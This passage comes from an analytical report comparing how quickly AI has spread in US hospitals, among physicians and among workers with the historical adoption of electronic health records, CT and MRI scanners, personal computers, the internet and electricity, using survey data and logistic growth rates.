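The 2025 survey listed 16 uses of AI. The most common, at 73 percent of hospitals, was ambient documentation, in which AI scribes like Cleveland Clinic's draft notes. Seventy percent of hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks, about 55 percent to help interpret medical images, and 54 percent to support clinical decisions. The least common use, at 26 percent, was summarizing a patient's chart when the patient transfers from another place of care.

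Hospitals that reported any use reported 9.4 of the 16 on average. Across all hospitals, including those without AI, the average is about 7.4.

The range of uses can expand quickly even when adoption grows slowly. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals with predictive AI rose by 5 percentage points. Among hospitals that had it, the share using it for billing rose from 36 to 61 percent, and the share using it for scheduling from 51 to 67 percent.

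These figures measure depth of adoption only by the number of tasks. A hospital counts as using AI for a task even if only one department does, so a hospital that reports nine uses could have nine small pilots. Staff surveys are a better way to measure how many of the staff use AI.

### What doctors report

The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for doctors, surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. The full results, in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), show that 72 percent used AI for at least one listed purpose. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives the share using AI in their practices as 81 percent, more than double the 38 percent of 2023. The full results do not support that wording, because the 81 percent includes 9 percent who were unsure which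 AI tools their practice offered.

The most comparable figures for doctors' use of AI in the American Medical Association (AMA) surveys are 38 percent in 2023, 48 percent in 2024 and 72 percent in 2026, so use slightly less than doubled. Even these figures are not fully comparable, because the AMA changed the survey. It added an "unsure" option in 2024, and for 2026 it lengthened the list of uses from 15 to 17 and began to include partly completed questionnaires. The AMA also warns that some of the rise may come from doctors getting better at recognizing AI in tools they already had.

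Physicians reported 2.3 uses on average, up from 1.1 in 2023. The AMA's list overlaps with the AHA's in a few places:

| Task | Hospitals using AI for it, 2025 | Physicians using AI for it, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 73% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 42% | 19% |
| Discharge documents | 34% | 30% |
| Chart summaries | 33% | 28% |

The categories do not match exactly. The AMA's category for visit notes also covers billing codes and charts, and its category for discharge documents includes care plans and progress notes, so some doctors with an ambient scribe may have ticked the discharge category. Even if no doctor ticked both, the two would total 58 percent, well short of 73 percent.

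Part of the gap arises because only 24 percent of the AMA's respondents listed a hospital as their practice setting. Doctors are also concentrated in large hospitals, which adopt AI more often than small ones, and this narrows the gap. The rest is most likely because many hospitals with an ambient scribe have given it to only some of their doctors, or because many doctors who have it do not use it.

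The use of AI that grew fastest among doctors was summarizing medical research and standards of care. In 2026, 39 percent of physicians used it for this, up from 13 percent in 2024. The hospitals' list does not include this use, and doctors can do it on their own, so the share of doctors using AI could keep rising while the hospital figures stay flat.

Doximity, an online professional network, surveys its own members. TechTarget reports that the share using AI rose from 47 percent in April 2025 to 63 percent in January 2026, a logistic growth rate of about 0.9 a year. The AMA's figure for almost the same date was higher, at 72 percent, perhaps partly because the AMA gave respondents a list to choose from, as the Atlanta Fed did with executives.

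More than half of physicians use AI daily, according to the latest survey, published in November 2026 and reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026). A year earlier, 12 percent of all US workers used generative AI for their job every day. Doctors seem to be far ahead of the general workforce, but the size of the lead is uncertain. Doximity (2026) counts more than 85 percent of US physicians as members, so limiting the survey to members excludes few doctors. The greater risk is that members who use digital tools a lot are more willing to answer an online network's survey about AI.

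### What insurers pay for

Insurance claims, like Ramp's payment records, do not depend on what survey respondents know. American doctors and hospitals bill insurers with numbered codes, and a few AI services have their own codes. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports 14,133 uses of eleven such services in private insurance claims from 2018 to 2023. These involved 8,272 of about 16 million patients, or roughly one in 1,900.

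Billed AI services grew from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, or about 83 percent a year. Three quarters of them were a single kind of analysis, in which software uses a CT scan to estimate how well blood flows through the heart's arteries. The growth rate therefore mostly reflects this one product category.

One patient in 1,900 is hard to reconcile with 55 percent of hospitals using AI on medical images, even allowing for the two-year difference in dates. The main reason for the gap is that most medical AI has no billing code. By August 2026, regulators had cleared 1,357 AI medical devices for sale, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). An earlier claims study by Wu, summarized in *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology*, compared more than 500 approved devices with just 16 procedures that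 doctors could bill with AI-specific codes.

Zhang and colleagues note that their claims data may miss AI that is built into a scanner, runs on a hospital's own computers or reaches doctors through the electronic health record. A hospital that pays for a sepsis model or an ambient scribe from its own budget also generates no separate claim. Counts based on claims are therefore a minimum, probably far below actual use.

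Claims also cannot show how many hospitals have adopted AI over time, because they count services to patients, not institutions. They can rise even when no additional hospital has adopted AI, if insurers start paying for a service that hospitals already provide. Many AI codes are temporary "Category III" codes, which let doctors record a new service but, as *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* explains, do not guarantee that an insurer will pay for it.

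## How electronic health records and medical scanners spread

Electronic health records (EHRs) took about 45 years to reach nearly every American hospital, or about seven, depending on when the count starts. El Camino Hospital had a computer system on a ward in 1969. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine, a nonprofit body that advises the US government on health, called for paperless records within ten years. In 2004, three years after that deadline, 11.6 percent of hospitals had a fully automated EHR, according to one of the estimates collected in *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH* (Everson, Rubin and Friedman, 2020). HITECH, a 2009 law, paid hospitals and doctors to use EHRs, and by 2015 about 96 percent of hospitals had a system that met federal standards.

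A technology's year zero is the date from which a comparison counts its age. For electronic health records (EHRs), starting at 1969 includes decades when the software was expensive and few hospitals wanted it, while starting at 2008 or 2009 includes almost only the subsidized years. Most charts of EHR adoption start at 2008 because the American Hospital Association's IT survey began that year.

### The 9 percent baseline

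Those charts usually start at 9 percent. Jha and colleagues analyzed the 2008 survey in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and reported that 9 percent of hospitals had a "basic" EHR. A hospital needed all ten functions on a list, each in at least one clinical unit, so one with nine counted the same as one with none. The functions ranged from recording patients' demographic details electronically, which 84 percent of responding hospitals did, to recording physicians' notes, which 27 percent did. Politicians and journalists then dropped the word "basic", and in 2013 the White House announced that just 9 percent of hospitals had adopted EHRs in 2008.

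Everson, Rubin and Friedman went back to the same answers and counted how many functions each hospital had:

| Functions in place, out of ten | Share of hospitals with at least this many, 2008 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9% |
| 9 | 21% |
| 8 | 37% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 6 | 59% |
| 1 | 92% |

Letting hospitals miss one function more than doubles the share that pass, and letting them miss two quadruples it. Requiring every function on a long list lowers the share sharply even when each function is common. If 90 percent of hospitals have each of ten functions, and the gaps fall at random, only 35 percent (0.9 to the tenth power) have all ten. In 2008 the gaps were not random. Hospitals usually added electronic drug ordering and physicians' notes well after the other eight functions, so many otherwise advanced hospitals failed on those two.

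The 2020 paper also allowed for wrong answers by treating a hospital's ten answers as imperfect signs of a single underlying level of computerization and giving each hospital a margin of error. For 30 percent of hospitals, that margin extended to a full score. The 30 percent is an upper bound, because the method moves up hospitals that may have under-reported but does not move down any that may have over-reported.

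Other definitions put the 2008 figure even higher. The table shows the logistic growth rate for each definition, assuming hospitals reached 96 percent in 2015 and the ceiling is 100 percent.

| What counted as an EHR in 2008 | Share of hospitals | Implied growth rate to 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten basic functions | 9% | 0.78 |
| "Fully implemented", by the hospital's own account | 17% | 0.68 |
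| All ten functions, allowing for survey error | up to 30% | 0.58 |
| Stage 3 or higher on an industry scale that runs from 0 to 7 | 42% | 0.50 |
| At least one of two advanced functions (independent hospitals only) | 48% | 0.47 |
| At least partly implemented | 73% | 0.31 |

A technology goes from 12 to 88 percent adoption in about five years at a rate of 0.78, and in almost thirteen years at a rate of 0.31. The hospitals are the same from the top row to the bottom, except that the fifth row covers a narrower group.

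None of these rates is quite right, because the 96 percent at the end counts certified systems, which meet the government's requirements but may lack some of the ten functions of a basic EHR. In 2011, 72 percent of hospitals had a certified EHR and only 28 percent had a basic one. Everson, Rubin and Friedman point to a 2019 Kaiser Health News chart that put the 9 percent for 2008 next to the 72 percent for 2011. Those figures give a growth rate of about 1.1 a year, while using the ten-function definition for both years gives about 0.46. Later surveys using that definition found that fewer than half of hospitals had a basic EHR in 2012 and more than half did in 2013, so growth after 2011 was at least as fast as the lower rate.

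The 73 percent is the more useful starting point for comparing EHRs with AI. The AHA's figure of 81 percent for AI in 2025 includes every hospital with at least one AI tool, and the nearest equivalent in 2008 is a hospital that had at least begun to install an EHR. Comparing the 81 percent with the 9 percent would match the loosest definition of AI adoption with the strictest definition of EHR adoption.

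The 2020 paper emphasizes a different figure, that hospitals had on average 5.8 of the ten functions of a basic EHR, or 58 percent. This measures depth, so it doesn't belong on a chart of adoption. Its closest AI counterpart is the average of 7.4 uses out of 16 that hospitals reported in 2025, although the lists of functions and uses are both somewhat arbitrary.

### Doctors' offices

Doctors who work outside hospitals adopted electronic health records (EHRs) more slowly. In 2008, 17 percent of them had a basic EHR, compared with 9 percent of hospitals, but the definition of a basic EHR required eight functions for doctors and ten for hospitals. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* (Barker, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports that adoption rose by 87 percentage points among hospitals and 61 among doctors between 2008 and 2021, which gives 96 and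 78 percent.

The doctors' figures imply an average growth rate of about 0.22 a year, or some 18 years to go from 12 to 88 percent. This estimate is rough because the federal series, like the hospital series, switches from counting basic EHRs to counting certified ones in 2014, and because a 13-year average would not show a fast start followed by a stall. The survey also counts doctors rather than practices. A clinic with 200 doctors adds 200 to the total when it buys a system, so the share of practices with an EHR was probably lower than 78 percent.

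Single functions could spread much faster than whole systems. The share of prescribers who sent prescriptions electronically went from 7 percent in 2008 to 92 percent in 2021, a rate of about 0.39. The share of hospitals whose systems let patients see their records online went from 24 percent in 2012 to 97 percent in 2017, a rate of about 0.93. By then most hospitals already had the software the feature depended on, and federal policy encouraged adoption. Generative AI integrated with the EHR, which grew at about 1.2 between 2024 and 2025, is also added to an installed system, so online access for patients may be a better precedent for it than the EHR itself.

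Hospitals and doctors took longer to start sharing electronic records with other organizations than to start using the records themselves. Barker and colleagues track whether hospitals find, send, receive and integrate records across organizations. The share that did all four at least sometimes rose from 23 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2023. Among office doctors, the share was 16 percent in 2021.

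### CT scanners

Computed tomography (CT) scanners, which combine X-rays taken from many angles into images of slices of the body, arrived in the United States in 1973. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, kept a list of every scanner in operation. The office's *Policy Implications of the Computed Tomography (CT) Scanner* (1981) reports that the country had 45 at the end of 1974 and 475 at the end of 1976. Buyers installed about 480 more in 1977 but only 270 in 1978, and the country had 1,471 in May 1980.

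CT spread fastest in 1977, at about 40 machines a month, while intensive care units never exceeded 20 a month in the 1960s. OTA thought more generous insurance payments might partly explain the difference. It also noted that some medical technologies spread quickly from the start. Doctors began using chemotherapy for leukemia almost at once, apparently because they had little else to offer, and its use then rose or fell as results came in.

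Counting machines says little about how many hospitals had one. Of 5,881 community hospitals, 1,015 had a CT scanner in May 1980, or 17.3 percent. The share depended heavily on size:

| Beds | Share of community hospitals with a CT scanner, May 1980 |
|---|---|
| Under 100 | 0.5% |
| 100–199 | 9.2% |
| 200–299 | 30.6% |
| 300–399 | 57.9% |
| 400–499 | 70.0% |
| 500 or more | 84.9% |

Nearly half of the hospitals had fewer than 100 beds and had bought almost no CT scanners. The national share therefore makes CT adoption look slow, though most hospitals likely to need a scanner had one within seven years. Money mattered as well as size. Neither Bellevue, a public hospital in New York with 1,258 beds, nor Cook County Hospital in Chicago, with 1,326, had a scanner.

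The slowdown after 1977 looked like the top of an S-curve. In its closing chapter, *Summary and Conclusions*, OTA called CT a textbook case of logistic growth and suggested that the market might be approaching its limits, although it allowed that hospitals might have rushed to buy in 1975 before new purchase-permit rules took effect. *The Diffusion of Two Diagnostic Technologies among Hospitals in New York State* (Haddock and Begun, 1988) tested the pattern formally and found that CT and an earlier technology, the automated chemistry analyzer, both followed a logistic curve closely, with a higher growth rate for CT. Hospitals with many admissions or ties to a medical school adopted both machines early.

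A good fit to the early data did not show how many CT scanners the country would eventually have. In 2001 the United States had 6,635, according to AuntMinnie's *IMV MarketStat #20*, a summary of an industry census. That was four and a half times the number in 1980. Many of the added machines were second or third scanners, since 42 percent of hospitals with 200 to 399 beds owned more than one by then. Scanners had also improved. Hospitals that bought in the rush of 1975 typically got a machine that could scan only the head, and OTA had warned that whether the market was saturated depended on the type of scanner. Around 1980 the market for early scanners in big hospitals was probably close to full, but the overall CT market still had room to grow.

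Forecasters had also overestimated adoption. In January 1978, when a CT scanner cost $300,000 to $700,000, *Computed Tomography Scanners* (1978), a report by the federal auditor GAO, warned that as many as 2,500 might be running by 1980. The actual number was about 1,000 lower.

### MRI

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which makes images with magnets and radio waves instead of X-rays, came to the United States around 1981 and at first spread more slowly than CT. Steinberg and Cohen (1984), in *Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Imaging Technology*, reported about 34 systems in the country by October 1983. Hillman and Schwartz (1986), in *The diffusion of MRI*, counted 151 at the end of 1984, and a year later the number had passed 215. The table compares the two scanners by calendar year on the US market, counting 1973 as CT's first year and 1981 as MRI's.

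| Year on the market | CT scanners | MRI scanners |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | – |
| 3 | – | about 34 |
| 4 | 475 | 151 |
| 5 | about 955 | more than 215 |

After four years, CT led MRI by about three to one, and after five years by more than four to one. *Magnetic Imagers Become Important Diagnostic Tool*, a December 1985 *Los Angeles Times* report, gives nearly the same five-year comparison, with 921 CT scanners to 215 MRI scanners.

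Whether CT spread faster than MRI depends on which year counts as MRI's first. The first MRI systems were experimental, and the Food and Drug Administration approved three companies' machines for sale only in spring 1984. CT never had such a trial period because it went on sale before Congress gave the agency broad powers over medical devices in 1976. Counting from 1984, MRI spread faster. The country had about 2,000 MRI units in 1990, the seventh year, according to *MRI* (1991), an update on the technology's spread, compared with roughly 1,430 CT units at the end of CT's seventh year.

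Steinberg and Cohen thought the approval process itself did little to slow MRI, since manufacturers could install as many experimental machines as they liked. But Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, would not pay for scans on an unapproved device and did not agree to cover MRI until November 1985. When CT was spreading, Medicare paid for scans almost without limit. By the time MRI arrived, Medicare had begun to pay hospitals a single sum for each stay, so a hospital that scanned an inpatient bore the cost itself.

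Price was another obstacle. An MRI system cost from about $800,000 to more than $2 million, and installing the strongest ones could add $1 million, partly because the building had to contain the magnetic field. A CT scanner of the time cost $600,000 to $1.2 million, according to Steinberg and Cohen. Buyers also had to choose among three kinds of magnet while the technology was changing quickly. The Veterans Administration bought only one system at first because it feared filling its hospitals with machines that would soon be obsolete. Some hospital chains ordered a few systems to evaluate, and others postponed buying. Most large hospitals already had a CT scanner, which radiologists still preferred for some urgent cases, such as head injuries.

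These pressures moved some MRI out of hospitals. By the end of 1985, about a third of the machines were in outpatient centers, where Medicare's fixed payment per stay did not apply. The share of CT scanners in private offices and clinics had stayed at about 19 percent from 1977 to 1980, and some buyers chose those sites to avoid delays in getting a hospital permit. Some smaller hospitals shared an MRI scanner, and by 1990 nearly 20 percent of units were mobile. A survey that asked hospitals whether they owned an MRI scanner would have missed the outpatient centers and undercounted the hospitals whose patients had access.

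### One machine and a whole record system

Scanners and EHRs both have large up-front costs, which make waiting sensible. Early buyers also risked being left with an outdated product. Large hospitals and those with more money tended to buy first, and the government's willingness to pay affected how fast the rest followed.

Scanners and electronic health records differ mostly in what happens after the purchase. A scanner sits in one department with trained staff to run it, and a hospital either has one in operation or does not. The scanner also earns money. One radiologist told the *Los Angeles Times* that an extra MRI patient a day could bring in more than $125,000 a year. A hospital that cannot afford a scanner can send its patients to a nearby hospital that has one.

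Hospitals add an EHR's functions over several years, so it has no single start date. In 2008, 55 percent of hospitals described their EHR as partly implemented and only 17 percent as fully implemented. Nurses, doctors and pharmacists all have to change how they work, and a hospital can't use a neighboring hospital's EHR in place of its own. Insurers pay a fee for each outpatient scan but not each time a doctor opens a record, so the financial return on an EHR has to come from savings, better billing or a subsidy.

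Some AI tools are more like scanners, and others are more like EHRs. Software that estimates blood flow from a heart scan resembles a scanner because one department uses it for one task and it has its own billing code. An ambient scribe for every doctor in a hospital changes daily work as an EHR does, but the hospital can try it in one clinic first and usually needs no new building or machine. The CT adoption curve is therefore a reasonable guide to the first kind of product, but neither the CT curve nor the EHR curve fits the second very well.

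## Putting AI, computers, the internet and electricity on one scale

AI has spread faster than the personal computer, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The internet took around five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report*. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a study of Korean workers, also found that generative AI spread much faster at first than the internet had.

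Any comparison of how fast these technologies spread depends on the year chosen as each one's starting point and on the measure of speed. That measure can be the number of years a technology takes to reach a given share of users or the rate at which that share grows.

### Choosing year zero

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, measure each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product. They use the IBM PC of August 1981 for computers and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI. For the internet they use April 1995, when the National Science Foundation closed its own network and let the internet carry commercial traffic. They chose these dates partly from ChatGPT's answers about each technology's first mass-market product. They note that three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and that starting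 there would make computer adoption look slower. They preferred the IBM PC because it was the first computer to sell more than a million units.

The best feature of the comparison is that its survey questions match. In 1984 the Current Population Survey, the US government's main labor survey, began asking employed people whether they directly used a computer for their job. Bick and his coauthors copied the question and replaced the computer with generative AI. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC came out, 25 percent of workers said they used a computer, and in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, 27 percent said they used generative AI. Bick and his coauthors concluded in their working paper that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC.

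The *Management Science* version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* revises the estimated share of workers who had used generative AI in the previous week from 23 to 27 percent, and changes the conclusion from "as fast as" the PC to "faster than" it. The comparison was close enough in 2024 for a four-point revision to change the result, but the gap has since widened.

The 1984 question covered any computer, including mainframe terminals, which some workplaces had used long before the IBM PC. The 25 percent therefore includes some computer use that did not involve PCs, and PCs spread more slowly than the series suggests.

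Esposito and Zhang divide each technology's history into a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. They start earlier, counting from the first usable product, which gives 1977 for computers, 1995 for the internet and February 2019 for generative AI, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2. They treat the IBM PC and ChatGPT as the mass standards, so the two teams agree on the history and differ only on which event to count from.

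The table shows how long each technology took to reach a little under half of American workers under both choices.

| | Workers using it for their job | Years since first mass-market product | Years since first usable product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 45% in May 2026 | 3.5 (from 2022) | 7 (from 2019) |
| Internet | 42% in 2001 | 6 (from 1995) | 6 (from 1995) |
| Computers | 46% in 1993 | 12 (from 1981) | 16 (from 1977) |

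Generative AI is well ahead of computers in both columns. It stays ahead if the count starts at the breakthrough, which Esposito and Zhang date to 1971 for computers (the microprocessor) and 2012 for AI (AlexNet, an image-recognition network). Counted that way, computers took 22 years and AI took 13 or 14. The size of the lead depends on the start dates. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the results of the same survey, reports that AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time PCs took. Counting from 1977 for PCs and 2019 for AI, it took a little under half the time.

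The comparison with the internet is different because the result depends on the start date chosen for generative AI. Generative AI was faster if counted from ChatGPT (3.5 years against the internet's six) but slower if counted from GPT-2 (seven years against six). The two tie if the count for AI starts around the beginning of 2020.

Dating AI's start to GPT-2 in 2019 is harder to defend than dating it to ChatGPT. GPT-2 was a research model, and an ordinary office worker had no practical way to use it for a job. ChatGPT is a somewhat late starting point, since programmers and copywriters could already pay for tools built on models OpenAI released after GPT-2. The internet's 1995 date is also debatable, because universities had used the network for years and the Mosaic browser came out in 1993. Starting the internet in 1995 and AI in 2019 therefore probably pairs a late date with an early one.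 Together, these points favor AI somewhat, but not enough to say without qualification that it spread faster than the internet. A writer who makes that claim should give the starting dates with it.

For use of any kind, at work or elsewhere, AI is again either far ahead of the internet or level with it, depending on whether the count starts with ChatGPT or GPT-2. Bick and his coauthors found that internet use rose from 20 percent of Americans in year two to 60 percent in year seven. According to the tracker, 61 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release and seven and a half after GPT-2's. AI's lead over the PC is largest outside work, where 34 percent used generative AI after two years and only 5 percent used a home computer after three. Home computers were expensive, and many AI tools are free.

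### Electricity in factories and homes

Esposito and Zhang measure electricity's adoption from 1896, when a transmission line first carried power from Niagara Falls to Buffalo. Eight years later, electric motors supplied a tenth of the power in American factories. By October 2026, between seven and eight years after GPT-2, 24 percent of US businesses used AI.

Electricity's share of factory power measures how heavily factories used it, while the share of businesses using AI measures how many have adopted it, so these figures don't show that AI is spreading faster than factory electricity did. Esposito and Zhang also compare unlike measures when they set the 24 percent of businesses using AI beside the 25 percent of workers who used computers in 1984.

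The closest measure of depth for AI is the share of working hours in which people use it. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the tracker's estimate for May 2026 as 6.3 percent, and the August estimate was 5.3 percent. Electric motors supplied about 4 percent of factory horsepower in 1898 and 10 percent in 1904, so their share in 1900, four years after Niagara, was probably between 5 and 6 percent. By this measure, AI is about level with electric motors if we count from ChatGPT. It is behind them if we count from GPT-2, since motors were at about 9 percent seven and a half years after Niagara.

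An hour of work with a chatbot and a unit of horsepower are obviously different things, and 1896 is a late start for electricity. Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, and counting from there, motors took 22 years to supply a tenth of factory power. The evidence on depth is too rough to rank the two technologies. It does suggest that the very large lead AI seems to have over electricity comes partly from comparing any use of AI with the amount of work that electricity did. (Why factories took so long to gain from motors is a question about redesigning the work.)

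Adoption at home is easier to compare. Esposito and Zhang estimate that 39 to 45 percent of adults used generative AI five to six years after GPT-2. Internet access reached that share of households in its fifth year, PC ownership in its 22nd and electric service in its 26th. Counting by household favors the older technologies, because a household counts even if it has only one user.

The Anthropic report also mentions that electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after it reached cities. That figure measures the lag between two groups of users, so it cannot be compared with the time AI took to reach a given share of the whole population.

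### Growth rates, which need no year zero

Comparing technologies when equal shares of people use them is one way around the problem of year zero. Bick and his coauthors compared computers in 1984 with generative AI in 2024, when about a quarter of workers used each. Graduates were about twice as likely as other workers to use either one. Men used AI more, but women had used computers more, because so many secretaries had them. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) applies the method to 16 European countries, using an official survey that has asked about internet use since 2002 and about generative AI since 2025. This method is good for studying who adopts a technology, but it doesn't measure how fast adoption happens.

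The logistic growth rate measures speed without a year zero. It needs only two readings from the same series. If the share was s₁ at time t₁ and s₂ at time t₂, and K is the ceiling, then

b = [ln(s₂ / (K − s₂)) − ln(s₁ / (K − s₁))] / (t₂ − t₁)

The share of workers using the internet at work rose from 16 percent in 1997 to 42 percent in 2001. With a ceiling of 100 percent, ln(16/84) is −1.66 and ln(42/58) is −0.32. The difference is 1.34, and dividing it by four years gives a rate of 0.33 per year. The formula uses only the gap between the two dates, so the result is the same whether the internet began in 1995, in 1993 or in the 1960s. Dividing 4 by the rate gives the rough time adoption takes to rise from 12 to 88 percent, which here is 12 years.

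The next table applies the formula to AI and the older technologies, with a ceiling of 100 percent for each. The worker and business figures are those Esposito and Zhang collected, mostly rounded to whole numbers. The EHR figures come from *Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals* (2016), a brief from ASTP, the federal health technology office. The figures for computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, come from NEJM Journal Watch.

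| Technology | Share of what | Period | Start and end | Growth rate | Rate in another period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI integrated with the EHR | Hospitals | 2024–25 | 31.5% to 61% | 1.22 | – |
| Certified EHR | Hospitals | 2011–14 | 71.9% to 96.9% | 0.83 | 1.00 (2012–13) |
| CAD | Older women's screening mammograms | 2001–06 | 3.6% to 60.5% | 0.74 | 0.98 (2001–03) |
| Basic EHR, all ten functions | Hospitals | 2011–14 | 27.6% to 75.5% | 0.70 | 0.43 (2008–11) |
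| AI, narrow Census question | Businesses | 2023–25 | 3.7% to 10% | 0.51 | – |
| AI, broad Census question | Businesses | 2025–26 | 17% to 24% | 0.47 | – |
| Internet | Workers | 1997–2001 | 16% to 42% | 0.33 | 0.22 (1997–2003) |
| Generative AI | Workers | Mid-2024 to May 2026 | 33% to 45% | 0.25 | 0.15 (to August 2026) |
| Predictive AI integrated with the EHR | Hospitals | 2023–24 | 66% to 71% | 0.23 | – |
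| Electric motors | Factory horsepower | 1898–1940 | 4% to 90% | 0.13 | 0.16 (1898–1904) |
| Computers | Workers | 1984–93 | 25% to 46% | 0.10 | 0.07 (1984–2003) |

Among workers, generative AI has grown more than twice as fast as computers did and somewhat more slowly than the internet. This agrees with the year-zero comparison, in which AI led both technologies but only its lead over the PC was robust.

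The two business rows show almost the same rate, even though the Census Bureau's change of question nearly doubled the level of AI use. The business rate therefore seems fairly robust to how broadly the question defines AI. The table has no series for the share of firms that used a computer or the internet, so the 0.5 for business AI can be compared only with rows that count something else.

### How far to trust the rates

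Each rate in the table is calculated from two readings, so it depends heavily on the period chosen. The share of workers using the internet rose only from 16 percent in 1997 to 26 percent in 2000, then jumped to 42 percent within about a year and stayed there until 2003. This pattern may reflect a change in the survey as much as a change in internet use at work. The internet's rate is 0.20 if the period ends in 2000, 0.33 if it ends in 2001, and 0.22 if it ends in 2003, which is slightly below generative AI's 0.25.

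The figure for generative AI is just as fragile. The share of workers using it rose from 40.7 percent in November 2025 to 45.2 percent in May 2026, then fell to 40.5 percent in August. Ending the series in August cuts the rate from 0.25 to about 0.15. Each round of the survey reaches some 3,000 workers, so chance alone would rarely produce a fall of nearly five points. Either use dipped or the August sample was unusual. Not all other surveys show a dip. Telecompaper's *GenAI now used by 75 percent of US adults* reports that 47 percent of US workers used AI for their job, up from 31 percent in March 2025, a rate of about 0.4. The research is by the CCIA, a technology trade association with an interest in high numbers, but it is a reason to wait for another reading before concluding that growth has stopped.

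The worker rates also leave out the start of AI adoption. Few workers can have used generative AI before ChatGPT, and a third of them did by mid-2024. If the share was 1 percent when ChatGPT came out, the logistic growth rate over those first 20 months, roughly, was above 2 a year, about nine times the rate since, so a single logistic curve does not fit the whole period. The table compares AI after its early rapid growth with the internet when it was still at 16 percent, which makes AI look slower than a full record would.

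The assumed ceiling on adoption affects the size of the rates more than their ranking. If at most 60 percent of workers would ever use each technology, the rates become 0.46 for the internet, 0.45 for generative AI and 0.17 for computers. The internet's lead over AI nearly disappears, but AI remains well ahead of computers.

The kind of adopter may affect the speed of adoption more than the technology does. Hospitals fill the top of the table, businesses the middle and workers most of the bottom. One decision by a hospital system can add dozens of adopters, while workers mostly decide individually, and many have jobs with little use for a chatbot. Rows that count the same kind of adopter are much safer to compare. The gap between 1.22 and 0.25 does not prove that medicine is adopting generative AI five times as fast as the rest of the economy.

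Even then, users can differ in how much they use a technology. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month and a bank clerk who worked at a terminal all day in 1984 each count as one user. In their 2026 study of what workers do with generative AI, Bick and colleagues found that in most occupations and tasks where it is used, fewer than half of workers use it.

### Did hospital AI outpace electronic health records?

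Richwine and colleagues write that the speed of generative AI adoption in hospitals is "relatively unique" in the history of health information technology, faster even than the subsidized adoption of electronic health records (EHRs) between 2011 and 2014. Their figures of 32 and 77 percent mix two definitions, so a fair comparison counts only generative AI integrated with the EHR.

Generative AI spread faster than the basic EHR. The share of hospitals with all ten basic EHR functions grew at 0.70 a year from 2011 to 2014, and at 0.75 in its best single year. Generative AI grew at 1.22, though sampling error could put that anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.35. In percentage points, generative AI gained almost 30 in a year, while the basic EHR never gained more than 17.

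Survey timing could lower the rate slightly. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* says the 2024 survey ran from April through September and the 2025 survey from April to October. If hospitals answered 14 months apart on average instead of 12, the rate would be 1.05, still well above the basic EHR's.

The certified EHR is a harder test. With a ceiling (K) of 100 percent, its rate was 0.83 from 2011 to 2014, but the share peaked at 97 percent and then slipped to 96. With a ceiling of 97, the rate from 2011 to 2013 was about 1.2, the same as generative AI's. A difference of a point or two in K changes the result greatly when the share is close to the ceiling, so this comparison is best called a draw. It is also less relevant, because possessing a certified EHR meant having a legal agreement with the vendor, which is not the same as adopting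 it, according to the previous year's edition of the federal brief (Charles, Gabriel and Searcy, 2015).

The definitions of adoption favor AI, since a hospital needed ten working functions to count as having a basic EHR but needs only one generative tool to count as using generative AI. Online access for patients is a fairer comparison because it is also a single added feature. It spread at about 0.93 a year, so generative AI is still ahead, but by a smaller margin.

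Generative AI has spread through hospitals faster than basic EHRs did, but so far for only one year. Basic EHR adoption grew at 0.6 to 0.75 a year for four years running, from 2010 to 2014. Predictive AI has spread more slowly. The share of hospitals with predictive models in the EHR grew at 0.23 a year from 2023 to 2024, about a third of the basic EHR's rate under the subsidies. If generative AI keeps growing at 1.22, about 84 percent of hospitals would have it in their EHR a year after the 2025 survey. At the basic EHR's pace of 0.70, about 76 percent would.

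## Subsidies, payment rules, mandates and permits

American hospitals adopted the basic EHR at a rate of about 0.7 a year while the federal government was paying them to do so under HITECH, a 2009 law. AI has no such subsidy, so comparing the two rates requires an estimate of how fast EHRs would have spread without the payments. Researchers who have tried to estimate this counterfactual disagree about how much the law achieved.

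Governments and insurers affect how fast institutions adopt a technology. They can pay for it, with either a lump sum for having it or a fee for each use. They can require institutions to adopt it, or come close by cutting the income of those that don't. They also decide whether an institution may buy or use it at all. HITECH combined payments to institutions that adopted with the threat of later cuts for those that did not.

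### What HITECH paid

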